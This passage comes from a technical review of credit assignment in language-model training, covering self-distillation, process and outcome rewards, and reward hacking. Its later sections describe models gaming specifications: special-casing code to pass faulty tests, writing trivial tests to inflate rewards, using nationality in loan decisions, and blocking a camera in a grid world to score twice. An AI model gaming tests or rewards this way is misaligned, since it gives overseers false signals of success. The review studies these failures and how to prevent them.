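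Some of the gap would appear even with a perfect teacher. After "Dividing 80 by 0.8 gives £", the model may already give "100" a probability of 0.99, and no solution could raise that log probability by more than about 0.01. Many task tokens are this predictable, while a sentence can usually open with several different words. The average signal on task tokens can therefore be low even if the signal is strong on the few numbers that decide the answer.

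The two categories also don't separate form from content cleanly. "Wait" counts as a style token, but it often begins a correction. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt with a written critique of the student's answer. After errors in logic puzzles, the teacher's most likely token changed to a marker such as "Wait" or "But" at 23.9% of positions, compared with 7.7% after correct sentences. With only the solution in the prompt, the figure was 4.9% after both errors and correct sentences. Credit for substance can therefore go to a word classified as style.

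### Subtracting the score from a wrong solution

Pan and colleagues' remedy compares the teacher's prediction given a correct solution with its prediction given wrong ones. The wrong solutions are the student's own failed answers to the same problem, which the prompt presents as if they were correct. If both kinds of solution change the phrasing in the same way, the change cancels. With $K$ wrong solutions $w_k$, the new score is

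$$e^{\mathrm{ctr}}_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t}) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(y_t \mid x, w_k, y_{<t})$$

The table extends the jacket example with invented probabilities and one wrong solution, which adds the 20% back on.

| Token | Question only | With correct solution | With wrong solution | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.39 | 0 |
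| "0.8" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

The method, RLCSD, uses a smooth function to limit each score to between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds it to the GRPO advantage without changing the advantage's sign. In a correct answer with an advantage of 1, "0.8" would get 1.44 and "Wait" would stay at 1. With the ordinary score, the two tokens would get 1.24 and 0.61, so training would encourage "Wait" less than the surrounding words.

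Pan and colleagues repeated the measurement with the contrastive score and found a much smaller gap between style and task tokens. They then trained four models on mathematics and on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The table gives average accuracy. For the four earlier self-distillation methods, it shows only the best result in each row.

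| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | Best earlier self-distillation | RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 51.9 | 55.1 | 52.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 75.5 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.6 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, mathematics | 77.3 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic | 47.6 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 60.1 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
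| Qwen3-8B, logic | 59.6 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, logic | 56.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 66.1 |

In mathematics, GRPO, which gives every token the same credit, beat on every model all four earlier methods that gave each token its own signal. RLCSD beat GRPO in every comparison, by 0.1 to 1.4 points in mathematics and 3.3 to 7.4 in logic. The logic training puzzles had four to eight characters, and RLCSD also led GRPO on harder puzzles of the same kind, with nine, ten and eleven characters, for all four models. Each of these twelve tests had only 100 puzzles, so a lead of a few points in one test is weak evidence, but RLCSD leading in all twelve is unlikely to be chance. On two agent benchmarks, household tasks and online shopping, its overall lead over GRPO was less than one point.

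The best evidence that the content of the signal matters comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B with RLCSD but replaced the contrastive score with the ordinary one. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.8% in mathematics and from 68.2% to 61.5% in logic, both below GRPO. Both versions assigned credit token by token, so whether this beat GRPO's uniform credit depended on the score used. The contrastive score also kept mathematics responses from shrinking, so some of its benefit could come from longer answers rather than better-placed credit.

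### Does the phrasing reach the student?

A large score on a token doesn't guarantee that training will change how often the student writes it, but some direct evidence shows students picking up the teacher's phrasing. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that got only the question at test time still wrote phrases such as "the given solution", which make sense only for a model with a solution in its prompt. In those experiments, just 3.08% of tokens accounted for 51.78% of the total absolute score.

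Pan and colleagues looked for a similar effect with separate teachers. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model as the student and compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers. One was a general instruction-following model, and the other was a base model trained with GRPO on mathematics, whose style was closer to the student's. The instruction-following teacher's predictions differed most from the student's at words such as "The", "If" and "Thus", at paragraph breaks and at the end of the text. The mathematics teacher's predictions differed most at digits, symbols and words such as "subsets".

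The instruction-following teacher was slightly better at mathematics than the other teacher, averaging 34.9% against 32.5%, but the student learned less from it. The student's accuracy rose from 5.1% to 15.7% with the instruction-following teacher and to 20.7% with the other. Pan and colleagues infer that the instruction-following teacher passed on its phrasing more than its ability. They measured where the signal fell and how accurate the students became, but not whether the students adopted the teacher's phrasing. The teachers also differed in their training, so style may not be the only reason for the gap.

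Two other studies found that style tokens can stay almost unchanged despite a strong training signal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and looked for the kinds of token on which the two still disagreed after training had levelled off. These were mostly mathematical delimiters, whitespace, digits, and markers such as "So" and "Wait", and made up about 18% of the student's output. Further training hardly reduced the disagreement, and experiments that removed these tokens suggested they contributed little to reasoning.

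In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) removed or reduced the loss wherever the student had written a marker such as "wait", "but" or "check", because their teacher tended to lower the probability of these words. In four runs, the use of markers changed by between −0.3% and +1.1% relative to ordinary training, and accuracy did not improve. Updates on the other tokens could still have affected the markers, because a model's predictions share parameters, and the runs were short and used LoRA. Knowing where the signal falls is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the trained student writes.

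### Checking the score against success

Token scores used as credit should be higher for tokens that make success more likely. One simple test is to add up the scores in each answer and check whether the totals separate right answers from wrong ones. Perfect credit would always pass this test, because each token's score would be the change it causes in the probability of success, and an answer's total would be the final result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the starting probability. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, every right answer to it would total 0.6 and every wrong one −0.4.

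In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, using problems from the 2025 AIME competition. For each answer, another language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but incorrect one. The token score compared the teacher's predictions when its prompt included the helpful explanation with its predictions when the prompt included the incorrect one, much as RLCSD compares solutions. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the centred scores over each answer and calculated the AUC, the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one. The AUC was 0.505, or 0.474 after they adjusted for answer length, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

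The inputs contained the necessary information, since an external judge given the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues' explanation is that finding an error requires comparing the answer with the solution, which a teacher that only predicts the next token never has to do. In their tests on mathematics and logic problems, scores based on a solution neither stood out at known errors nor reliably separated right and wrong answers to the same problem. When the teacher scored the answer with a critique by GPT-5.2 in its prompt, the signal stood out at errors and lowered the probability of the wrong tokens. The effect was much weaker when a 1.7-billion-parameter student wrote the critiques of its own answers.

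Nguyen and colleagues also trained the model with five versions of the token score, adding each to an advantage based on whether the answer was correct.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 64.2% |
| Token score, reduced where the model is confident | 33.9% |
| Token score, extreme values limited | 27.5% |
| Both adjustments | 30.0% |
| Token score with a full KL correction | 24.2% |
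| Token score with a partial KL correction | 25.0% |

All five did far worse than uniform credit. The score may not be the only cause, since the way the loss used it may also have contributed. In three of the versions, the token term could range from −0.5 to 0.5. If seven of eight answers to a problem are right, each right answer has an advantage of only about 0.14 in this set-up, so a token term of −0.5 would penalize a token in a correct answer. RLCSD's limit on sign changes prevents this. When Pan and colleagues dropped the GRPO advantage and used the contrastive score alone, accuracy fell by 2.7 points in mathematics and 5.8 in logic.

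The same check gave a different result in biology. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to match a teacher that had the correct answer in its prompt, using questions from the science benchmark SciKnowEval. With the model's thinking mode off, the AUC was 0.924, and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3%. With it on, the AUC was 0.813, and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. They did not compare this with GRPO, but Shen and colleagues did for the same model and subject and found that self-distillation had a large advantage.

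### When token credit helps

These contrasting results suggest that token credit helps when it measures a token's contribution to the outcome. RLCSD also meets this condition. In Pan and colleagues' checks, the average contrastive score was positive for 98.9% of right answers and had the wrong sign for fewer than 8% of wrong ones. When they instead used only the wrong solution least similar to the student's mistake, 51% of wrong answers had the wrong sign.

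*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the condition with a broader comparison of 16 kinds of extra information across three agent benchmarks and three student models. The best predictor of a student's improvement was how strongly the signal stood out at mistaken steps. How much the information helped the teacher solve the task did not reliably predict that improvement.

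The evidence is not conclusive. Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics and biology experiments differed in their models, scores and training methods as well as their subjects. A high AUC for whole responses also doesn't show that the right tokens get credit. A teacher with the correct answer in its prompt will favour that answer wherever the student states it, and those few tokens could separate right responses from wrong ones even if the scores on the reasoning were useless.

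Not every gain from self-distillation depends on accurate credit, either. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a solved example of a different problem, which can't show where the student's answer went wrong. This produced the most accurate student in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B rose from 28.5% to 45.0% when the teacher had the solution to the same problem, and to 55.8% when it had the unrelated example. Physics examples reduced accuracy and often led to endless repetition, so the kind of example mattered.

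Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that a teacher with no solution could also help if it predicted in thinking mode while the student answered directly. On their main mathematics test, the student gained 1.8 points when the teacher had no solution and 3.1 when it had a polished one, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In these cases the student may be learning a general way of working from the teacher, which would raise accuracy without identifying the tokens that mattered. The benefit also depends on the student. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the same extra information can help instruction-tuned models and harm thinking models.

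### Preferring answers that resemble the example

Self-distillation can also favour one correct method over another. The objective rewards answers that the example solution makes more likely, which usually means answers that resemble it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derived the effect for a version in which the example is one of the student's own correct answers. If the original model prefers correct answer $y_1$ to correct answer $y_2$ by a factor of $k$, the best policy prefers it by

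$$k\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar e(y_1) - \bar e(y_2)}{1+\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar e(y)$ is the total token score of an answer, averaged over the possible examples. Suppose the model solves the jacket problem by dividing by 0.8 three times as often as it does by first finding 1% of the price. Most examples will then use division. If that gives division answers a total score 0.69 higher, and there is no KL penalty, the factor rises from 3 to 6. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, both answers earn the same reward, so the best policy keeps the factor at 3.

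Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this with a route-finding task in which some correct routes were short and others were long. The self-distilled model did well on graphs like those in training, but its routes were less varied than those of models trained with GRPO. When the researchers changed the graphs so that fewer routes worked, the self-distilled model solved none of them. The token-level signal made the model generalize worse, which its accuracy on the training task didn't show. The two training methods differed in more than granularity, so the narrowing comes from what the scores reward and not necessarily from scoring individual tokens.

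### What changes when people are the judges

The condition is harder to check in preference training. When a checker grades the answers, a score that separates right from wrong has at least some connection to correctness, but a score that perfectly separates chosen from rejected answers could measure only style. If every preferred answer and no rejected one opens with "Happy to help!", a score that credits only the greeting will pass the test. The same doubt applies to RTO's token rewards, which are also log-ratios between two versions of a model and so measure what preference training changed rather than what the judges valued.

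Preference votes may not determine how much weight a reward model should give each feature of an answer. Suppose the model scores an answer as $aL + bC$, where $L$ is its length and $C$ is how confident it sounds. If the preferred answer in every pair is one unit longer and one unit more confident, the votes determine only the sum $a+b$. The weights could be 2 for length and 0 for confidence, 0 and 2, or 1 each. A developer who wants to remove a bias toward length might subtract 1 from $a$. The new reward would still favour length in the first case, penalize length and favour confidence in the second, and favour confidence alone in the third. All three corrected rewards still predict identical votes on the original pairs, but they would train different policies.

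Lamparth and colleagues call the resulting failure reward bias substitution. Their length-penalty experiment, described at the start, is an example. They lowered the reward model's score for each response by $\lambda$ per 100 tokens. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, showed no significant change.

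One likely reason is that hedging adds tokens. With $\lambda$ at 8, each token lowers the reward by 0.08, so a ten-token warning that the answer may be wrong lowers it by 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a reward 0.8 higher than another's is preferred 69% of the time. Dropping the warning saves tokens and loses little reward elsewhere, particularly since reward models tend to favour confident answers. But the fall in accuracy could have a separate cause, such as less room to work toward an answer.

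This experiment changed the reward but not how it was divided among tokens, since GRPO still gave every token in a response the same advantage. It is therefore not evidence that finer credit shifts bias from one feature to another. But a method that takes credit away from style tokens could have similar side effects if the feature it suppresses is correlated with features it leaves alone. Lamparth and colleagues found one such correlation in 14,375 responses to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. Training a model to write shorter responses could therefore also favour flattery, although it had no measurable effect of this kind in their training runs.

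Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. Twelve reported better results from the trained model but did not report changes in other features, such as confidence.

Among the preference experiments described earlier, Yu and colleagues' work on image descriptions came closest to testing whether finer credit improves substance. They kept the corrections fixed and counted factual errors, and found that putting extra weight on the corrected segments made little difference to the count. Chen and colleagues' comparison of sentence and token credit did not measure factual errors separately.

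## Reasoning and conclusions: what each kind of credit teaches

Another response to the jacket question, answer C, reads: "20% off means £20 off, and £80 plus £20 is £100." The result is right, but only because 20% of £100 happens to be £20. For a jacket that costs £40 after the same discount, the method gives £60 instead of £50. Outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, gives answer C the same reward as answer A, which reaches £100 by a sound method. Process supervision scores each step, and would reject the first step of answer C.

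Most experiments that compare credit for reasoning with credit for conclusions use mathematics problems with known answers. In some experiments, people labelled steps as correct or incorrect, but none of the training described in this section used people's preferences between responses.

### Similar scores, different reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it on those with the right final answer. For process supervision, they trained it on solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave its most common answer. Annotators then looked for wrong steps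 in 200 solutions per model that had reached the right answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar accuracy, but the model trained only on final answers had faulty reasoning behind 19.8% of its right answers, compared with 11.4% for the other model. The size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The rates would be 7.9% and 4.8% if only errors marked by both annotators counted, and 31.7% and 18.0% if errors marked by either one counted.

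"Faulty" also covers more than bad logic. Annotators marked the reasoning as wrong in one solution that states a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then correctly calculates that he uses 12 in two days. Human-written solutions teach a model how to phrase its working as well as how to reason, so part of the gap could come from wording. They also contain far more information than final answers, at hundreds of tokens per problem rather than one to four.

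Uesato and colleagues then trained two reward models. One learned from final answers to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly. The other learned from 9,856 human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Using the reward models to choose among solutions from the model trained on human solutions reduced the rate of faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4% with the outcome-trained one and to 3.5% with the step-trained one.

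The outcome-trained reward model apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcomes it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is less likely to make the result wrong.

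They also used both reward models for further training. With the outcome-trained one, they kept the best of 96 complete solutions. With the step-trained one, they generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the best. The rate of faulty reasoning was 3.4% when they selected whole solutions and 3.8% when they selected single steps. There is no sign that selecting step by step produced sounder reasoning, though the annotators' ranges are too wide to rule out a modest difference, and the step-trained reward model had started from the outcome-trained one's parameters.

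The way training used final answers made a bigger difference. Starting from the model with five worked examples, Uesato and colleagues compared keeping every solution with the right answer against keeping the one that the outcome-trained reward model scored highest. Neither method used step labels. When the same kind of reward model chose the test solutions, the rate of faulty reasoning was 12.4% with the first method and 5.5% with the second.

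All the models got 60% to 70% of final answers wrong on pre-algebra problems from a harder dataset, with no clear trend by type of supervision. The test measured only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the sounder reasoning carried over.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Outcome supervision doesn't reward sound and faulty reasoning equally overall, because faulty reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. Suppose that a share $s$ of a model's solutions are sound, that sound solutions are right with probability $a$, and that faulty ones are right with probability $b$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is $sa + (1-s)b$. The average advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, are

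$$\hat A_{\text{sound}} = (1-s)(a-b), \qquad \hat A_{\text{faulty}} = -s(a-b)$$

If half the solutions are sound, with $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0.1, then sound solutions average +0.4 and faulty ones −0.4. Training so discourages faulty methods overall, even though each lucky solution like answer C gets +0.5. The strength of this effect depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$. If every jacket in the training data had originally cost £100, answer C's method would work every time, and training would not favour answer A's method over it.

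*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a theorem along these lines and supports it with measurements. Its test, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts has a correct answer and correct reasoning. Training with rewards for answers alone raised this score for every $K$ up to 1,024. The improvement began early in training and extended to questions the model had not trained on.

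This is compatible with Uesato and colleagues' results, because the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises a model's rate of right answers from 40% to 80%, while the share of those answers with faulty reasoning rises from 10% to 20%. Right answers with sound reasoning then rise from 36% to 64% of all attempts, and those with faulty reasoning rise from 4% to 16%. But a user who sees a right answer has less reason than before to trust the reasoning behind it, because that reasoning is twice as likely to be faulty.

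### What checking the steps adds

Step labels can help by exposing right answers reached by bad reasoning and by showing where a wrong solution went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) separated these two effects by training small reward models on identical solutions. Some learned from a large reward model's step labels up to the first mistake, some from the large model's verdict on the whole solution, and some from an automatic check of the final answer.

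The step labels worked best for picking correct solutions. They added only the location of the first mistake to the same labeller's overall verdicts, so knowing that location was useful. The overall verdicts worked better than the answer check, which accepts solutions like answer C.

Lightman and colleagues trained their largest reward model on 800,000 human labels of individual solution steps. When it chose among many sampled solutions, its choice was correct for 78.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes, though the two had different training sets. They deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so these results show how well a reward model can judge solutions, not what a policy learns from it.

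Later experiments put step checks into the policy's own reward. The table applies three such rewards to the jacket answers, assuming a checker accepts every step of answer A, one of two steps in answer C and none in answer B. The figures in brackets are each reward minus the average of the three.

| Response | Final answer only | 20% answer, 80% steps | Answer, only if every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
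| A: sound and right | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+0.47) | 1 (+0.67) |
| C: faulty but right | 1 (+0.33) | 0.6 (+0.07) | 0 (−0.33) |
| B: wrong | 0 (−0.67) | 0 (−0.53) | 0 (−0.33) |

Training encourages answer C when the reward checks only the final answer, but barely encourages or discourages it when the reward also checks the steps. Every part of a response still gets the same credit, so with the strictest reward, training discourages the correct sum "£80 plus £20 is £100" as much as the mistake before it. Checking the steps adds information to the reward without making the credit more granular.

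Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested all three kinds of reward on models whose entire training they controlled. They generated word problems from graphs that show which quantities depend on which others, so a program could check each step. They first trained 100-million-parameter models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used GRPO to train them on problems with 11 to 14. The hardest test problems had 15 to 20 operations.

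Adding step checks to the reward raised the success rate of single attempts on the hardest problems by 4% to 5% and reduced structural errors in the solutions. Weighting the reward 20% on the answer and 80% on the steps gave the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning. The strict reward also improved results substantially.

This is good evidence that the benefit extended beyond the training problems, since the test problems needed longer chains of reasoning. However, a test solution counted as correct only if its answer and every step were right. The models trained with step checks had therefore been trained for what the test measured, while a model trained only on answers could reach the right answer and still be marked wrong for a bad step. Some of the gain could come from fewer right answers with bad steps rather than more right answers.

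The strict reward helps explain the result. Like the outcome reward, it is always 0 or 1, so it gives no credit for partial progress. Its benefit must come from withholding credit from right answers reached through bad steps.

### When step rewards made the reasoning worse

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found that step rewards can raise accuracy while damaging the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. The process reward was the proportion of the model's steps whose results matched the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy in the table covers all 1,319 test questions. The other columns cover a sample of 45 and give the share of solutions with logically valid reasoning and the average difference in number of steps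 from the reference.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy and the least valid reasoning. The paper's measurements contradict its abstract, which describes the reasoning from process rewards as more valid and closer to the reference length. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions and structural inconsistencies in solutions from models trained on steps alone. Mistakes in derivation and arithmetic were more typical after training on answers alone.

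One likely reason is that the process reward checked each step's result but not whether the steps followed from one another. A model could also raise its score by repeating correct steps. If three of four steps are right, the reward is 0.75. Repeating those three raises it to six out of seven, or 0.86, if the checker accepts repeats. The length penalty would not apply to this seven-step solution if the reference solution had five steps. Palandye and colleagues did observe the model duplicating steps.

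The higher accuracy may have little to do with reasoning either. The experiment used five responses per problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all five attempts 59% of the time, and an outcome reward then gives GRPO nothing to learn from. A score for partial progress distinguishes between those failures. The process reward also wasn't independent of the outcome, because the last step of a GSM8K solution gives the final answer.

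Each result comes from a single training run, and 22% and 40% of the sample are only 10 and 18 solutions. The low score for the mix with 10% steps could easily be due to chance. The drop in validity still suggests that step rewards improve only what the step checker measures. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the steps determined a single score for each response, so despite its title the paper doesn't compare different granularities of credit.

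### Learning to find errors from verdicts alone

The reward model in Uesato and colleagues' experiment learned to check steps although its training labels came from final answers. In September 2026, Fan, Cong and colleagues reported a much stronger version of that result in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to judge solutions, not to write them. The judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, thinks in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Training uses GRPO, so the step labels, which nobody checks, get the same advantage as the verdict.

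The step labels still improved. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions. A reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels scored 56.5, though it started from a different base model. Earlier methods that also trained only on outcomes, but without written reasoning, scored below 30 with the same amount of data.

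Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about information. Let $R$ be the judge's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts writing, $Z$ its written thoughts, $Y$ the true step labels, and $D$ the true verdict. Let $P_e$ be the judge's error rate. The information that the thoughts add about the steps has a lower bound:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

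Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $P_e$. The judge bases its verdict on $R$ and $Z$, so if the verdict is usually right, the thoughts must have removed most of the uncertainty about $D$. Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty to $H_b(P_e)$. Information about the verdict that doesn't come through the steps is at most $H(D \mid Y,R)$, the uncertainty that would remain if one knew all the step labels, so the rest must be information about the steps.

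The bound is useful only under three conditions:

- The judge cannot already tell the verdict before it starts to think.
- Training makes the verdicts accurate.
- The validity of the steps nearly determines whether the solution is right.

Suppose that before the judge reasons, the verdict is equally likely to go either way, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that the step labels would predict the verdict with 95% accuracy, which leaves 0.29 bits. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the bound is $1 - 0.47 - 0.29 = 0.24$ bits. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, the bound falls just below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

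Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee is weak. A verdict has only two values, so the bound cannot exceed 1 bit. A judge could satisfy it by correctly concluding in its thoughts that "there is a mistake somewhere", without locating the mistake. The theorem also doesn't prove that the step labels the judge writes after thinking are correct. The evidence that the judge learns to find particular errors comes from the benchmark.

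In the experiments, the effect did weaken where the conditions failed. On tasks where agents use tools, a run can fail because the agent never took a necessary action, so the steps it did take are less informative about the outcome. On these tasks, the average gain in finding the first error was only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. When the judge had to give its labels without writing out its thoughts first, step-checking improved by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it could write them.

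Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in another way. Its overall verdicts improved quickly, but its step-checking peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the same model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both verdicts and step-checking. Uniform credit for outcomes can thus teach step-by-step checking, depending on the task and how the model already reasons.

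### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

The opposite problem is a right answer that comes after reasoning that points toward a bad one. In 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested what a model learns from such examples. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases in the prompt, at least one of which expected a wrong output. To pass that test, the code needed a special case that contradicted the problem description, and they counted any such special case as a hack.

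They first generated solutions with an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and 28% of the solutions were hacks. They then sampled up to ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, used a language model judge to remove any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand. This left 146 examples, all with honest code. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the instruction removed.

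After training, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on the same examples but kept the instruction in the prompt, hacking decreased. The honest code was identical in both cases, so the labels on the final answers cannot explain the difference.

The researchers' explanation is that training reinforced the reasoning as well as the code. The model mentioned test cases in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered a workaround for the faulty tests before settling on the correct logic. This fits Turner's earlier argument that what a model learns depends on how it produced an answer.

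The training was supervised fine-tuning, so it involved no rewards. The earlier formula for logits suggests why removing the instruction mattered. If a phrase about passing every test has a probability of 0.5 with the instruction and 0.05 without it, its logit gets a push of 0.5 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. If the model already writes honest code 90% of the time without the instruction, the push toward honest code is only 0.1. Training would then strengthen the model's interest in passing tests far more than its honesty.

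Results with other models fit this account. The same examples raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Those two models hacked often to begin with, so honest code was less expected and training reinforced it more strongly. All of these models still hacked more than they did when trained with the instruction left in. Because the effect appeared in models that hadn't written the examples, it can't come entirely from hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up.

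The experiment doesn't test training on the code alone, with no credit for the reasoning, which is the comparison that matters most for granularity. If hacking fell under that training, the reasoning tokens would be the cause of the increase, but if it still rose, the honest code must carry some trace of the instruction. The experiment also covers only one coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it.

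The same mechanism can work in the other direction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that generating responses with one prompt and updating the model on them with a suitably different prompt reduces test-gaming and deception. Misbehaviour increases strongly when the generation prompt encourages it and the update prompt does not.

Rewarding good reasoning directly could teach a model to write whatever reasoning the grader likes. OpenAI avoids grading its models' reasoning for this reason. In 2026, it reported that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for released models and found no clear harm.

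### How far back a reward reaches

Training has to determine how far back to assign credit for each reward, as well as which parts of a response earn one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to do something undesirable early on because it sets up a later reward. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high reward in a way the model's designers would not want.

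Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut off this route. Their method trains each step only on its own reward, where a step is a complete turn such as writing a set of tests. Ordinary training chooses an action at step $i$ for the sum of its reward and all later ones, while MONA uses only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's judgment of how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. Without approval, a model would have no reason to prepare for later steps. MONA changes both how far back a reward credits earlier actions and what information the reward contains.

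The experiments isolate the first change, because MONA and ordinary training used exactly the same rewards. In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming task and wrote ten test cases. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the task. Gemini then wrote code, and its reward was the proportion of its own tests that the code passed.

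Suppose careful and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the code passes 60% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones. With ordinary training, writing careful tests leads to a total reward of 1.5, and writing trivial ones leads to 1.9. With MONA, the test-writing step receives 0.9 in both cases, so training gives the model no reason to make the tests easy.

The results followed this pattern across ten runs of each method. Ordinary training led to tests that were correct but far too simple, many with the same expected output. The measured reward rose, but the code did badly on held-out, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Both models wrote overly simple tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this. In a second two-step task, about loan applications, ordinary training led the model to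 base decisions on nationality, which it was supposed to ignore, but MONA did not.

A small grid world allowed longer sequences. An agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block. The agent could score twice by first pushing one block in front of the camera. Only agents that optimized beyond the next step learned this trick. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizon it still performed well without the trick.

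This is stronger evidence than most step-reward experiments provide that the routing of credit matters, because the behaviour changed while the feedback stayed the same. It doesn't contradict the shaping theorem, because ignoring later rewards changes which policy is best. The drawback is that a step gets no credit for what it makes possible, which Farquhar and colleagues accept to remove the incentive to set up later rewards.

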